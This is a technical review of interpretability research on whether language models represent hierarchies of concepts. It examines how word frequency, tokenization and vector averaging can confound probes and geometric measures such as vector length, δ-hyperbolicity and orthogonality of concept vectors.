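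With one common optimizer setting and batches of 4,096 tokens, κ exceeds 1 for tokens below about 4.1 on the Zipf scale and exceeds 10 for tokens below about 3.1. Many names of specific animals would fall in that range. Batches of four million tokens would lower both thresholds by about three points, so only extremely rare tokens would fall below them. Where the effect occurs, scores fall faster than log frequency among rare tokens, so a control that is linear in log frequency would leave some of the frequency signal.

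The optimizer also affects the lengths of token vectors. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models that differed only in how Adam treated these vectors. Standard Adam keeps a separate running average for each token, while their variant, Coupled Adam, uses one average for all tokens. In a 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the correlation between a token's frequency and the length of its vector was −0.66 with standard Adam and 0.77 with Coupled Adam. Standard Adam could therefore explain why a study finds longer vectors for specific words than for general ones.

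### Frequency in hidden states

A probe on hidden states usually takes the vector at the position of the word under study. The frequency of that word, which the model has just read, could confound the probe. Much of the recent evidence, however, concerns the words the model is about to predict.

In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared vectors for whole texts from Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1 and Mistral with the unembedding vectors. The best-matching tokens were mostly common ones with little meaning, whatever the text was about. Similarly, in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the top predictions read from intermediate layers were often high-frequency tokens. A vector component that favors common tokens confounds a probe only if its size varies with the frequency of the word that the model has read. If the component is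 the same for every input, it adds the same amount to every word's probe score and the probe's constant b absorbs it, so it cannot separate "animal" from "beagle".

Older work on BERT-type models did measure the frequency of the word being read. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, studied two of the 768 coordinates in BERT's hidden states. Both correlated with token frequency much more strongly than randomly chosen coordinates did. The correlation was strongest in the first layers for one and in the middle layers for the other. Disabling both cut BERT's accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so the model's performance depends on the same coordinates that correlate with frequency.

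*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) found that hidden states of common tokens lay near the centre of the distribution and those of rare tokens lay further out. The correlation with log frequency was high in the lower layers and weakened in the higher ones. A probe on early layers is therefore probably more exposed to frequency than one on late layers, at least in models of this type.

Linear probes can also identify the current token, and *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they did so very accurately in the earliest layers and least accurately around the middle of the network. A probe that can identify "beagle" can memorise that "beagle" is specific. Researchers can control for this by testing on words that the probe did not see in training, but that doesn't control for frequency, because a direction that separates common from rare words works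 just as well on new words.

### Frequency and linear relations between words

Frequency can also affect whether a relation between two words looks linear. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a single linear map (a matrix plus a constant vector) from the hidden state of the subject to the hidden state from which the model predicts the object. They then tested whether using the map to edit a subject's hidden state would make the model give a different object, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. The share of successful edits measures how well the linear map describes what the model does.

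They compared this score with counts from the models' own training data. In OLMo, a family of open models, the score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and object occurred together, 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 with that of the object alone. Nearly perfect maps appeared once a relation's pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, about 2,000 times in GPT-J and about 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. These thresholds held regardless of how early in training a relation reached them.

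A model can answer correctly about a relation without having a good linear map for it. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time with a few examples in the prompt, but edits with the linear map worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had occurred together about 21 times on average in the training data.

If "is a" relations behave in the same way, a linear method would find the parents of common concepts more easily than those of rare ones. A researcher who compared "dog" and "animal" with "beagle" and "dog" might conclude that the model organises only the upper levels of the hierarchy linearly, when the lower pairs had just occurred together less often in the training data. A probe cannot identify a concept's parent from word frequency alone, but co-occurrence counts could still distort a claim about parents, mainly by making a relation that the model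 has learned look absent.

Merullo and colleagues also tested the reverse relationship by training a regression to predict how often an object occurred in the training data from how well the linear maps worked. For relations that the regression had not seen, its estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. The error can be much larger, as with the constellation Boötes, for which it predicted 974,550 occurrences when there were 2,817. Still, the quality of a linear representation predicts frequency well enough that a study comparing this quality across levels of a hierarchy needs to take frequency into account.

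### Averaging the vectors of a split word

For a split word such as "b·eagle", a researcher can use the first piece's hidden state, the last piece's, or the average over all pieces, and each choice can reveal the token count.

A word's first token is the worst place to take its vector in GPT-type models, where a hidden state depends only on the current and earlier tokens. The vector at "b" in "beagle" doesn't depend on "eagle", so it is the same for any word that starts with the token "b" in that context. The probe therefore receives a whole-word vector for "animal" but only a fragment's vector for "beagle". A probe that separates whole words from fragments will then appear to separate general words from specific ones.

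Averaging a word's piece vectors uses all the pieces, but it makes the spread of the resulting vectors depend on token count. Suppose, for simplicity, that piece vectors are independent draws around a common mean and that each coordinate has variance σ². The average of k pieces then has variance σ²/k per coordinate, so its typical distance from the mean shrinks by a factor of √k. With 4,096 coordinates and σ² = 1, the squared distance averages 4,096 for one-token words, 2,048 for two tokens and 1,365 for three. If the coordinates are also independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the squared distance within each group is below 100. The groups would then hardly overlap, and a probe could infer the token count of almost every word from its distance to the mean.

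The pieces of a real word are not independent. If the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, so for two pieces with a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 0.75σ². This reduction could still be enough to separate many words.

In the idealised case, a linear probe could not use this. Words with different token counts would still have the same mean vector, so a weighted sum of the coordinates would have the same average for all of them. Two common features of real studies remove that protection:

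- Tokens that start a word may have a different mean from tokens that continue one. If the two means are μ₁ and μ₂, the average over a word with k tokens has mean μ₂ + (μ₁ − μ₂)/k. The position along the line between the two means is then 1 for one token, 1/2 for two and 1/3 for three, and a linear probe can read it directly.
- Researchers often rescale vectors to length 1, for instance when they compare them by cosine. If the common mean is as long as the typical distance of a single piece from it, its share of the rescaled vector is about 0.71 for one token, 0.82 for two and 0.89 for four. A linear probe can pick up this difference as well.

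### How models assemble words from tokens

The last piece is a better choice because the model has read the whole word by then. Recent work shows that models combine the pieces there, but not immediately and not always successfully.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama 2 7B distinguishes real words from made-up ones. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 words, each two to four tokens long, while keeping typical word beginnings first and endings last. A simple classifier told words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy using the last token's hidden state, but only 61% using the second-to-last token's, so the signal depended on the word being complete.

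Kaplan and colleagues then split words that normally have a single token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the hidden state at the last piece was closest to the input vector of the original word. In the best layer, around the 15th of 32, this was true for more than 80% of words. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no original vector to compare with, so they instead inserted the last piece's hidden state into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. This worked for 64% of words with hidden states from layers 5 to 7, but for 22.6% it failed with every layer. Some of these failures may come from the repetition task rather than from how the model represents the word.

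The model also discards information as it combines a word's tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that in early layers, the last position of a multi-token word loses information about the tokens before it, while the position of a single-token word keeps information about the preceding token. A probe could therefore use how much information about the previous token remains in the vector to infer whether the tokenizer split the word.

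*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced how models assemble words from their pieces. It compared successful and failed splits that share a piece. In Llama 2 7B, for example, "fo·lder" produced a late hidden state with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to that of the unsplit "folder", but "fo·od" reached only 0.51 with "food". The study then copied the output of single components from a successful run into a failed one and measured how much closer the result came to the successful word.

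The model combined the pieces mostly in its second layer. The layer's attention, which moves information between positions, brought in a signal about the first piece. When the two splits shared their last piece, copying the attention output closed 53% of the gap. The layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, then combined that signal with the last piece. When the two splits shared their first piece, copying the feed-forward output also closed 53% of the gap, while copying the attention output closed only 1%. The same two steps appeared in all 12 models tested, though some needed as many as ten layers to complete them.

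When assembly fails, the model treats the last piece as all or part of another word. When "advanced" was split as "ad·vanced", the model predicted much the same continuations as for the whole word, but when it was split as "advance·d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" began "draft" or "diet". If assembly failed for "b·eagle", the vector could resemble that of "eagle", and a probe for parent concepts might classify beagles as birds.

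Busigin and Pinter found a single direction in the early layers that a linear probe can use to predict whether the model will assemble a word correctly, with an AUC of 0.94 for words in isolation and 0.97 in natural text. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. Busigin and Pinter tested only words that also exist as single tokens. If the result also holds for words that the tokenizer always splits, a probe for generality could use this direction to mark badly assembled words as specific.

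These findings affect how to interpret the common result that a probe's accuracy rises over the first few layers. With last-piece vectors, the input to the first layer contains only "eagle", and "beagle" becomes available a few layers later. Accuracy would rise as the model combined the pieces into words, even if it did nothing further to work out the words' place in a hierarchy. Artificial splitting can test this. If splitting "animal" in two lowers its generality score, the score depends on token count, because the word's meaning and frequency have not changed.

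### How well frequency alone can separate two groups

Take a list of general and specific words in which log frequency follows a normal distribution in both groups, with the same standard deviation. Let d be the difference between the group means in standard deviations. If one draws a general and a specific word at random, the difference between their log frequencies has mean d and standard deviation √2, both in units of the group standard deviation. The general word is therefore the more frequent one with probability

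AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows this for several invented values of d, along with the best accuracy that a single frequency cutoff can reach when the groups are equally large, which is Φ(d/2).

| Difference in log frequency (d) | AUC from frequency alone | Best accuracy from frequency alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 77% |
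| 2 | 0.92 | 84% |

Under these assumptions, no other rule based on frequency can do better. For comparison, picking the more frequent word was right for about 73% of WordNet pairs. That would correspond to a d of about 0.87 if the words in each pair had been drawn at random from two groups, but each pair came from a single chain.

Several weak confounds can add up to a strong one. Suppose frequency separates the groups by 1 standard deviation, token count separates them by 0.75, and the two are unrelated within each group. The best weighted sum of the two then separates the groups by √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 standard deviations. If we treat token count as roughly normal, the AUC rises from 0.76 with frequency alone to 0.81 with both. Matching the groups on frequency alone would still leave an AUC of 0.70 from token count.

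### What a difference of means measures

A concept direction can mostly reflect word frequency even if the model also encodes generality. Suppose the vectors have one direction for generality and another, at right angles to it, for log frequency, and that the general and specific groups differ twice as much along the frequency direction. The difference between the group means then has a frequency part of 2 and a generality part of 1. Its squared length is 2² + 1² = 5, and frequency accounts for 4 of that, or 80%.

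A word's score on this direction is proportional to twice its frequency coordinate plus its generality coordinate. Suppose "canine" has generality 1 and frequency −1, while "dog" has generality 0 and frequency 1. "Canine" then scores −1 and "dog" scores 2, so the direction ranks dog as the more general concept, even though this imaginary model encodes their generality correctly. Pushing hidden states along the direction to make the output more general would mostly make the model use more common words.

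Unlike the difference of means, a trained probe can give more weight to whichever property separates the groups more cleanly. But researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from memorising its training words. The penalty favours properties that vary a lot across the vectors, because the probe needs only a small weight to use them. If frequency accounts for more of the variation than generality does, the penalty makes the probe rely more on frequency.

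High accuracy doesn't show which property a probe uses. If every general word on a list is more common than every specific one, a probe that uses only frequency and a probe that uses only generality both score 100%. Testing on held-out words from the same list would not distinguish them, and neither would a list ten times as long with the same imbalance.

Accuracy is a little more informative when the groups overlap in frequency. If frequency alone can reach an AUC of 0.76 and the probe reaches 0.95, the probe must also be using something else, provided the frequency counts reflect the model's training text. That could be generality, token count, or whether a word names something tangible. Even if it is generality, the probe may still rely on frequency for much of its score, in which case its weights would not isolate a direction for generality.

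## Observational evidence: the geometry of word vectors

Some studies look for a hierarchy without training a probe. They measure the lengths of word vectors, or the distances or angles between them, and check whether the pattern resembles an "is a" tree. Length is one number per word, so it can support at most a level or a direction claim. Distances and angles can also be evidence about parents.

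### Vector length

*Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Yang, B B and colleagues, 2024) measured the input vectors of 28 words in four open models. Five were category nouns ("animal", "fruit", "number", "color" and "size"), and eleven were more specific words that mostly fall under them, such as "dog", "banana", "480", "purple" and "small". The table gives the average frequency and vector length of each group.

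| Model | Category nouns: frequency | Category nouns: length | Specific words: frequency | Specific words: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 292.6 | 0.499 | 97.1 | 0.569 |
| Gemma-7B | 292.0 | 3.765 | 114.3 | 3.998 |
| LLaMA-7B | 299.8 | 1.325 | 139.1 | 1.364 |
| LLaMA-13B | 299.8 | 1.494 | 139.1 | 1.501 |

In all four models the specific words had longer vectors on average. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign of hierarchy, with general concepts near the origin and specific ones further out. But the specific words were also rarer in every row, so a frequency effect would explain the averages just as well. The difference in length is 14% in LLaMA3-8B but under 0.5% in LLaMA-13B, where the lengths of the category nouns alone range from 1.453 to 1.532.

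The remaining twelve words make the generality reading harder to defend. Function words such as "to" and "is" had the shortest vectors, with an average length of 0.353 in LLaMA3-8B. These words are extremely common, but "to" does not name a general category that includes more specific ones. The specific group is also mixed, since it contains two numbers and several adjectives.

The frequencies come from sets of arithmetic problems, not from the models' training text, and one word dominates the average for the category nouns. In LLaMA3-8B's counts, the most common of the five (presumably "number") occurred 1,191 times, while the other four averaged 68. Those four were rarer than the specific words, yet their vectors were still shorter, averaging 0.51 at most. This would be evidence against a pure frequency explanation if the counts reflected the training text. But in ordinary text, "size"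 and "color" are probably much more common than "cow" or "480", and sixteen words are too few to settle the question.

Yang and colleagues describe the link between frequency and vector length as correlational and note that their data cover only arithmetic and commonsense tasks. The link also depends on the optimizer. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk reversed it by changing only how Adam treated token vectors, so length is a poor measure of generality.

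### What tree-likeness can show

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the distances between vectors resemble distances along a tree. Their measure, δ-hyperbolicity, uses sets of four points. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of two distances. On a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. Suppose dog and cow lie below animal, apple and banana lie below fruit, and animal and fruit share a parent. Counting steps, the sums are:

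- dog–cow plus apple–banana: 2 + 2 = 4
- dog–apple plus cow–banana: 4 + 4 = 8
- dog–banana plus cow–apple: 4 + 4 = 8

Each set of four points has a gap between its top two sums, and δ is half the largest such gap. Yang and colleagues divided 2δ by the largest distance between any two points, which gives 0 for a perfect tree. They treated the tokens of each prompt as the points and averaged over prompts. The averages ranged from 0.06 to 0.12, compared with 0.99 for a sphere and 0.62 for random graphs.

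These low values reveal little about meaning, because δ is calculated without using the words. Swapping the vectors of "dog" and "banana" would leave it unchanged. A low δ can show that the points fit some tree, but not that "dog" and "cow" share a branch of it.

The tree may also be a star, with every point attached directly to one centre. This happens when all points are equally far apart, because the three sums are then equal and δ is 0. Random vectors with thousands of coordinates come close to this. Distances between independent normal vectors with 4,096 coordinates vary by only about 1%, and by a rough estimate, fifty such vectors would have a relative δ of about 0.05, which is not far below the values for real tokens. Comparing real tokens with random vectors of the same dimension would therefore be more informative than comparing them with a sphere.

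Frequency could also produce a star, with common words at the hub near the origin and rare words far out in unrelated directions. The distances would again be tree-like. Yang and colleagues also point to the power law in token frequencies, which a branching process can produce, but they acknowledge that a power law alone does not establish a hierarchy.

Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning method, which adapts a model using hyperbolic geometry, improved average accuracy on arithmetic problems over the standard version of the method. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 43.7% to 44.4% for LLaMA-7B. According to their analysis, the method adds terms that depend on vector length. Because length tracks frequency, the gain does not show that the model was using a hierarchy of concepts.

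A stricter kind of tree-likeness is ultrametricity, which requires that

d(x, z) ≤ max{d(x, y), d(y, z)}

for any three points. It suits the leaves of a tree whose leaves are all equally far from the root. It does not suit a set that includes parents. Dog and cow are each one step from animal but two steps from each other, and 2 is more than 1. A model could represent "is a" distances perfectly and still fail this test.

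Chourasia, Ali and Patterson (2025), in *Uncovering Hierarchical Structure in LLM Embeddings with δ-Hyperbolicity, Ultrametricity, and Neighbor Joining*, applied both measures to protein language models. These models are trained on amino acid sequences, so their vectors have no hypernyms to represent. The ultrametricity check, as described, compares the longest of three distances with the sum of the other two. This is the triangle inequality, which all Euclidean distances satisfy, so the check cannot distinguish an ultrametric set from any other. To connect tree-likeness with meaning, a study has to compare the distances between word vectors with the distances between the same words in a hierarchy such as WordNet.

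### Concept vectors at right angles

Choe and colleagues, whose animal direction raises the scores of animal words, made a prediction about the angle between a concept's vector and what a more specific concept adds to it. This prediction does depend on which word is which.

For each WordNet concept they collected the single tokens that name it or anything below it, so the animal set includes all the bird words. They then whitened the unembedding vectors:

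g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄),

where γ̄ is the average unembedding vector and Cov(γ) the covariance over the vocabulary. Whitening moves the average to the origin and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. It does not remove frequency. If a weighted sum of the original coordinates gives log frequency, another weighted sum of the whitened ones gives it too.

The concept vector points in a direction along which the concept's words score both high and alike. With μ for the average of their whitened vectors and Σ for their covariance, it is

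ℓ = (uᵀμ) u, where u = Σ⁺μ / ‖Σ⁺μ‖

and Σ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ, a generalised inverse that exists even when Σ has no ordinary one. If the words vary equally in all directions, ℓ is simply their average μ.

The prediction follows from what such a vector should do. Adding the animal vector to the final hidden state should make animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals. Whatever separates birds from other animals must then lie at right angles to the animal vector:

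ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The bird vector is thus the animal vector plus a perpendicular part, which makes it the longer of the two by Pythagoras's theorem. In this theory, then, concept vectors get longer with each step down a chain. The length here is that of an averaged concept vector, not of the vector for the word "bird".

Choe and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. Each concept needed at least 50 words, so all of them are fairly general. Sakata and colleagues point out that the method also cannot handle names that the tokenizer splits. For true parent–child pairs, the cosine between the parent vector and the child's added part was close to 0, as predicted. Words held out of the estimation scored close to the expected value on their concept's vector, while random words scored near 0.

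Adding the vector that leads from plant to animal raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by an average of 5.1. It changed the log odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds for a typical pair of words still changed by a factor of about three in one direction or the other.

### Random categories and random vectors

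Two random vectors in a space with many dimensions are usually almost at right angles. With 2,048 coordinates, as in Gemma 2B, their cosine is typically about 0.02 in absolute value. Critics reran the published code on a list of emotions and on nonsense categories that grouped penguins with toasters. They found much the same right angles, even between joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions. They also found them after replacing the trained unembedding vectors with random numbers.

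The critics argued that whitening could produce the predicted relations by itself. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and the relations would then hold for any hierarchy, even an invented one. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens, far more than it has dimensions, so this can hold only approximately. The critics raised a similar objection to the finding that the vectors of sibling categories form the corners of a simple solid. A few random vectors in thousands of dimensions do so too, because none of them is likely to lie between the others.

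Park, first author of the original work, replied with new baselines. The cosine was far from 0 when the parent was a randomly chosen concept, so high dimension alone could not explain the result. But it was again close to 0 when the unembedding vectors were randomly shuffled. Park attributed this to set inclusion, meaning that every word in the child's set is also in the parent's.

Simple averages of random vectors show how that works. Take a parent with 100 words and a child with 50 of them, and give every word an independent random vector whose expected squared length is n. The parent's average p has squared length n/100. The child's average c overlaps with it through the 50 shared words, so that

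c · p = 50n / (50 × 100) = n/100.

The two quantities are equal, so p · (c − p) = 0. Any made-up hierarchy passes the test if the child's words are a subset of the parent's.

Choe and colleagues estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the parent's sample would not include all of the child's. In the example, the parent now has 70 words and the child 35, of which only about 70% are also in the parent's sample. The product c · p is still n/100 on average, but p now has squared length n/70, so the cosine is no longer 0.

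| Random vectors, parent of 100 words and child of 50 | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| All the child's words are in the parent's set | 0 |
| Independent 70% samples | −0.24 |
| Unrelated parent, no words in common | −0.58 |

The middle value is close to the cosine of −0.2 that Choe and colleagues emphasise for their shuffled vectors. With the real vectors and the same 70% samples, the cosine stayed near 0. The critics were right that the original right angles did not require any structure in the model, but this later result does require some, because the cosine stays near 0 only if the words of a category have a sizeable component in common, beyond the effect of the words that appear in both samples.

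The random-parent baseline makes it unlikely that that component came from all the words being English nouns in a vocabulary that also contains code and other languages. If every noun shared the same large component, a random parent would share it with the child too, and the cosine would again be near 0.

Sibling concepts give simpler evidence because siblings such as mammal and bird have few if any words in common, so set inclusion cannot make their vectors similar. In the real model, siblings had clearly similar vectors. After shuffling, sibling vectors were nearly perpendicular, while parent and child vectors remained similar because parents and children still shared words.

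If frequency mainly occupies one direction, it is a weak explanation for a component this large. After whitening, each direction has a variance of 1, while a whole vector in Gemma 2B has an average squared length of 2,048. A category whose words are one standard deviation rarer than average would share a component with a squared length of 1. In the example with 70% samples, moving the cosine from −0.24 to −0.05 would take a shared component with a squared length of about 630. Frequency effects may spread over several directions, as when rare words drift together during training, but they would have to be very large to move the cosine this much. The shuffle cannot rule them out directly, because it separates vectors from both the words' meanings and their frequencies.

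### A hierarchy from co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart offer an explanation for this geometry that needs neither word frequency nor any special mechanism for hierarchies. They start from how often two words occur near each other compared with chance. If P_ij is the probability of seeing words i and j together and P_i and P_j are their overall probabilities, the normalized co-occurrence is

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)).

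It lies between −2 and 2, and is 0 when the words co-occur as often as chance predicts and 1 when they co-occur three times as often as that.

Dividing by the overall probabilities removes word frequency from the expected value. If "beagle" became ten times as common but kept the same contexts, P_ij and P_i would both grow tenfold, and M* would not change. The random relabelling of "dog" as "dog2" distorted the frequency-sensitive hypernymy measures, but it would not affect M*, apart from sampling noise.

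In real counts, the noise depends on word frequency. Many pairs of rare words never co-occur, and Nava and Wyart stored only the pairs they observed, which in a sparse matrix normally amounts to entering 0 for the rest. A pair of rare words that co-occurs once can get a high score, because so few co-occurrences are expected by chance. Rare words may therefore have a few large entries and many zeros, a pattern their meanings do not explain.

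The central assumption is that M* depends only on the number of steps between two words in the WordNet tree. Nava and Wyart checked it on English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 positions apart and giving closer pairs more weight. Average M* fell roughly exponentially with distance, and they fitted the curve

f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d).

This gives 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for two siblings and 0.01 for words four steps apart. Such a function of distance is called a kernel. M* also fell with distance among pairs whose common ancestor was at the same depth, so the tendency of close pairs to have a deeper common ancestor does not fully explain the decline.

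### Depth modes and splitting modes

Word2vec, a widely used method for learning word vectors, approximately builds them from the main eigenvectors of M*. Each eigenvector defines one axis by assigning a value to each word, and its eigenvalue measures how much the vectors vary along that axis. If the tree is regular and M* depends only on distance within it, these axes can be worked out from the tree alone.

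Take a tree with organism at the top, plant and animal below it, flower and tree below plant, and bird and fish below animal. Using the fitted kernel for the 49 entries of M* gives seven axes, or modes. These are the four with the largest eigenvalues:

| Mode | Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
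| Plants or animals | 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Flower or tree | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird or fish | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The depth mode gives the same value to all words at the same level. Each splitting mode gives opposite values to the two branches below a word and 0 to all other words.

This pattern follows from symmetry. Bird and fish have the same distances to every word outside their own pair, so swapping them leaves the matrix unchanged. If a mode has the value +0.71 on bird and −0.71 on fish, their effects on any other word cancel exactly, so the mode never mixes with the depth modes. Nava and Wyart prove that this holds at every branching point of a regular tree. If the kernel is positive and falls with distance, the largest eigenvalue always belongs to a depth mode, and the leading splits are ordered from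 coarse to fine.

The depth mode appears here even though the calculation doesn't use word frequency. Words near the top of the tree have higher values because they are close to more of it. A depth axis in real vectors therefore doesn't have to come from frequency, but it could, since general words also tend to be more common and a language model has to encode frequency to predict well. Finding such an axis supports a claim about hierarchy level only if other evidence rules out frequency.

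Splits between siblings are much harder to explain by frequency, which cannot separate branches whose words are equally common. One branch's words may be more common than another's, so frequency could contribute to a particular split. But if the vectors encode frequency along a single direction, it can add only one axis, while all but the smallest trees have many splits.

### Tests in word2vec and Gemma

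Nava and Wyart tested the predictions on words that are a single token in Gemma 2B. This rules out token count as an explanation but excludes many rare and specific words. Removing ambiguous cases left 11,735 words. They built word2vec-style vectors with 2,048 coordinates directly from the co-occurrence matrix and compared them with Gemma's whitened unembedding vectors.

They sampled up to 5,000 regular trees from the WordNet tree for each possible top word. Each sampled tree has 15 words, and every word above the bottom level has two children. The theory predicts four depth modes and 11 splitting modes for such a tree. To test this, they measured how much the space spanned by the top k axes of the real vectors overlapped with the space spanned by the top k predicted axes. The score is 1 for a perfect match and averages k/15 for random axes. It mostly tests the depth axis when k = 1 and increasingly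 tests the splits as k grows.

Both kinds of vector scored well above two shuffled baselines. One baseline shuffled the vectors across the whole vocabulary. The other shuffled them only among the 15 words of each tree, which is a stricter test because each tree keeps the same vectors. The result also held with a different kernel and with trees of seven words, which raised the number of usable top words from 21 to 144.

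Hidden states matched the theory much less well. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma and a small Llama model single words such as "Cat" and took the middle-layer vector at the last token. The scores were above the baselines but far below those for unembedding vectors. The weaker match may partly reflect the bare prompts or the choice of layer, which they did not tune. The strong evidence for this geometry therefore comes from unembedding vectors, which are used to score the next word, and may not apply to the hidden states that most probes use.

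They also repeated the right-angle test on vectors calculated purely from the fitted kernel, which use distances in the tree but no word frequencies or trained language model. The cosines between each parent's vector and the part added by its child were again close to 0, though more spread out than in Gemma, and assigning parents at random moved them away from 0. The pattern can therefore arise without word frequency. It is also weak evidence that Gemma has a special mechanism for handling categories, because vectors that follow ordinary co-occurrence would show it anyway.

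### Shuffling within frequency bands

Neither of Nava and Wyart's shuffles preserves the relation between word frequency and depth in the tree. Words near the top of a real tree tend to be more common, but after shuffling, a rare word's vector is as likely to land at the top as at the bottom. The real vectors could therefore beat the shuffled ones partly because frequency varies with depth.

Shuffling vectors within frequency bands would measure that part. A researcher would sort the 11,735 words by frequency, divide them into, say, 20 bands of about 587 words, and exchange vectors only within each band. "Bird" might then get the vector of an equally common word for a tool or a feeling. The shuffle would roughly preserve the word frequency at each position in the tree while removing the meaning.

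Suppose the real vectors scored 0.80, the ordinary shuffle 0.40 and the banded shuffle 0.50 (invented figures). Frequency alone could account for 0.10 of the 0.40 difference between the real vectors and the ordinary shuffle, and the other 0.30 would need another explanation. If the banded shuffle scored no higher than the ordinary one, frequency alone would explain none of this difference. The bands need to be narrow enough that words within each have similar frequencies, but wide enough that few words receive their own vector or that of a word with a closely related meaning.

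Shuffling vectors only among words at the same depth of each tree would test the splits more directly. It would mix up the branches but preserve any average difference between levels, including one due to frequency. If the match with the predicted splits disappeared, depth and its usual correlation with frequency could not have produced it. Shuffling only among words of similar depth and frequency would also control for frequency differences between branches.

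## Trained probes and interventions on hidden states

Most trained probes read hidden states, where the geometry Nava and Wyart predicted was much weaker than in unembedding vectors. A probe can use coordinates that account for little of the overall variation, so it may detect a hierarchy that doesn't show up along the main axes. It can also detect word frequency and token count this way. Some researchers edit the hidden states as well, to see whether the probe's output or the model's next word changes.

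### Early probes

Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021), in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, trained a small neural network to decide whether one concept is an ancestor of another, which combines a parent claim with a direction claim. The network used hidden states at words in WordNet's definitions, where annotators had marked each word's sense. The researchers added an unrelated concept, such as table, to each true pair, such as poodle and dog. Only poodle–dog is correct among the six ordered pairs these three concepts make. The probe's F1 scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.84 across nine language models, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right and the share of true pairs that it finds.

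A probe that separates related from unrelated concepts perfectly but ignores their order could beat those scores. It would accept both poodle–dog and dog–poodle and reject the four pairs with table. If true and false pairs had equal total weight, as they did in training, its F1 would be 0.91.

Aspillaga and colleagues also counted how often each concept occurred in 38 gigabytes of web text. Scores fell for very frequent concepts, and in most models they fell for more specific ones too. Specific words tend to be rare, but because scores also fell for very frequent concepts, rarity alone doesn't explain the lower scores for specific ones. However, the researchers analyzed frequency and specificity separately, without holding either constant.

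A probe may also memorise words. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ravichander and colleagues (2020) probed BERT for hypernymy with 576 pairs. The probe's accuracy was above 90% when it had seen the specific word in training but not the hypernym, and below 60%, close to chance, when it had seen neither. A probe that relied on frequency would probably have been more accurate on new words, so memorisation looks like the bigger problem here.

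Cao and colleagues also report that a linear probe by Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021) accurately predicted WordNet depth, a measure of hierarchy level, from roughly twenty dimensions of BERT's representation space. Log frequency can be represented in one dimension, so those twenty could easily include it.

Lovón-Melgarejo, Moreno and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models with Hierarchy Properties*, compared distances between concepts instead of training a probe. They reasoned that a concept should be closer to its parent than to a sibling. BERT's vectors met this condition only 38% of the time, although they placed a concept closer to its siblings than to more distant relatives 75% of the time. Each vector was an average over all the tokens in a concept's name and definition, so the definition usually had far more influence than the name. Word frequency and token count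 therefore matter less here than the wording of the definitions, which may be more alike for two siblings than for a parent and child. The distance between two concepts is also the same in both directions, so it can't support a claim that the model encodes which one is the parent.

### Relative frequency in a direction probe

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether a linear probe can recognise how two words are related from a sentence that mentions both. They drew 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms from WordNet, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put each pair into three sentences such as "The word A relates to B". No word appeared in both the training and test pairs. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens in each sentence and trained the probe to choose among the five classes, so chance accuracy was 20%.

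In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy in the best layer was 75% for hypernyms and 84% for hyponyms. The two smaller models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2, reached 54% to 64% on these classes. Diera and Scherp describe no control for frequency or token count, such as a baseline probe that receives only those numbers.

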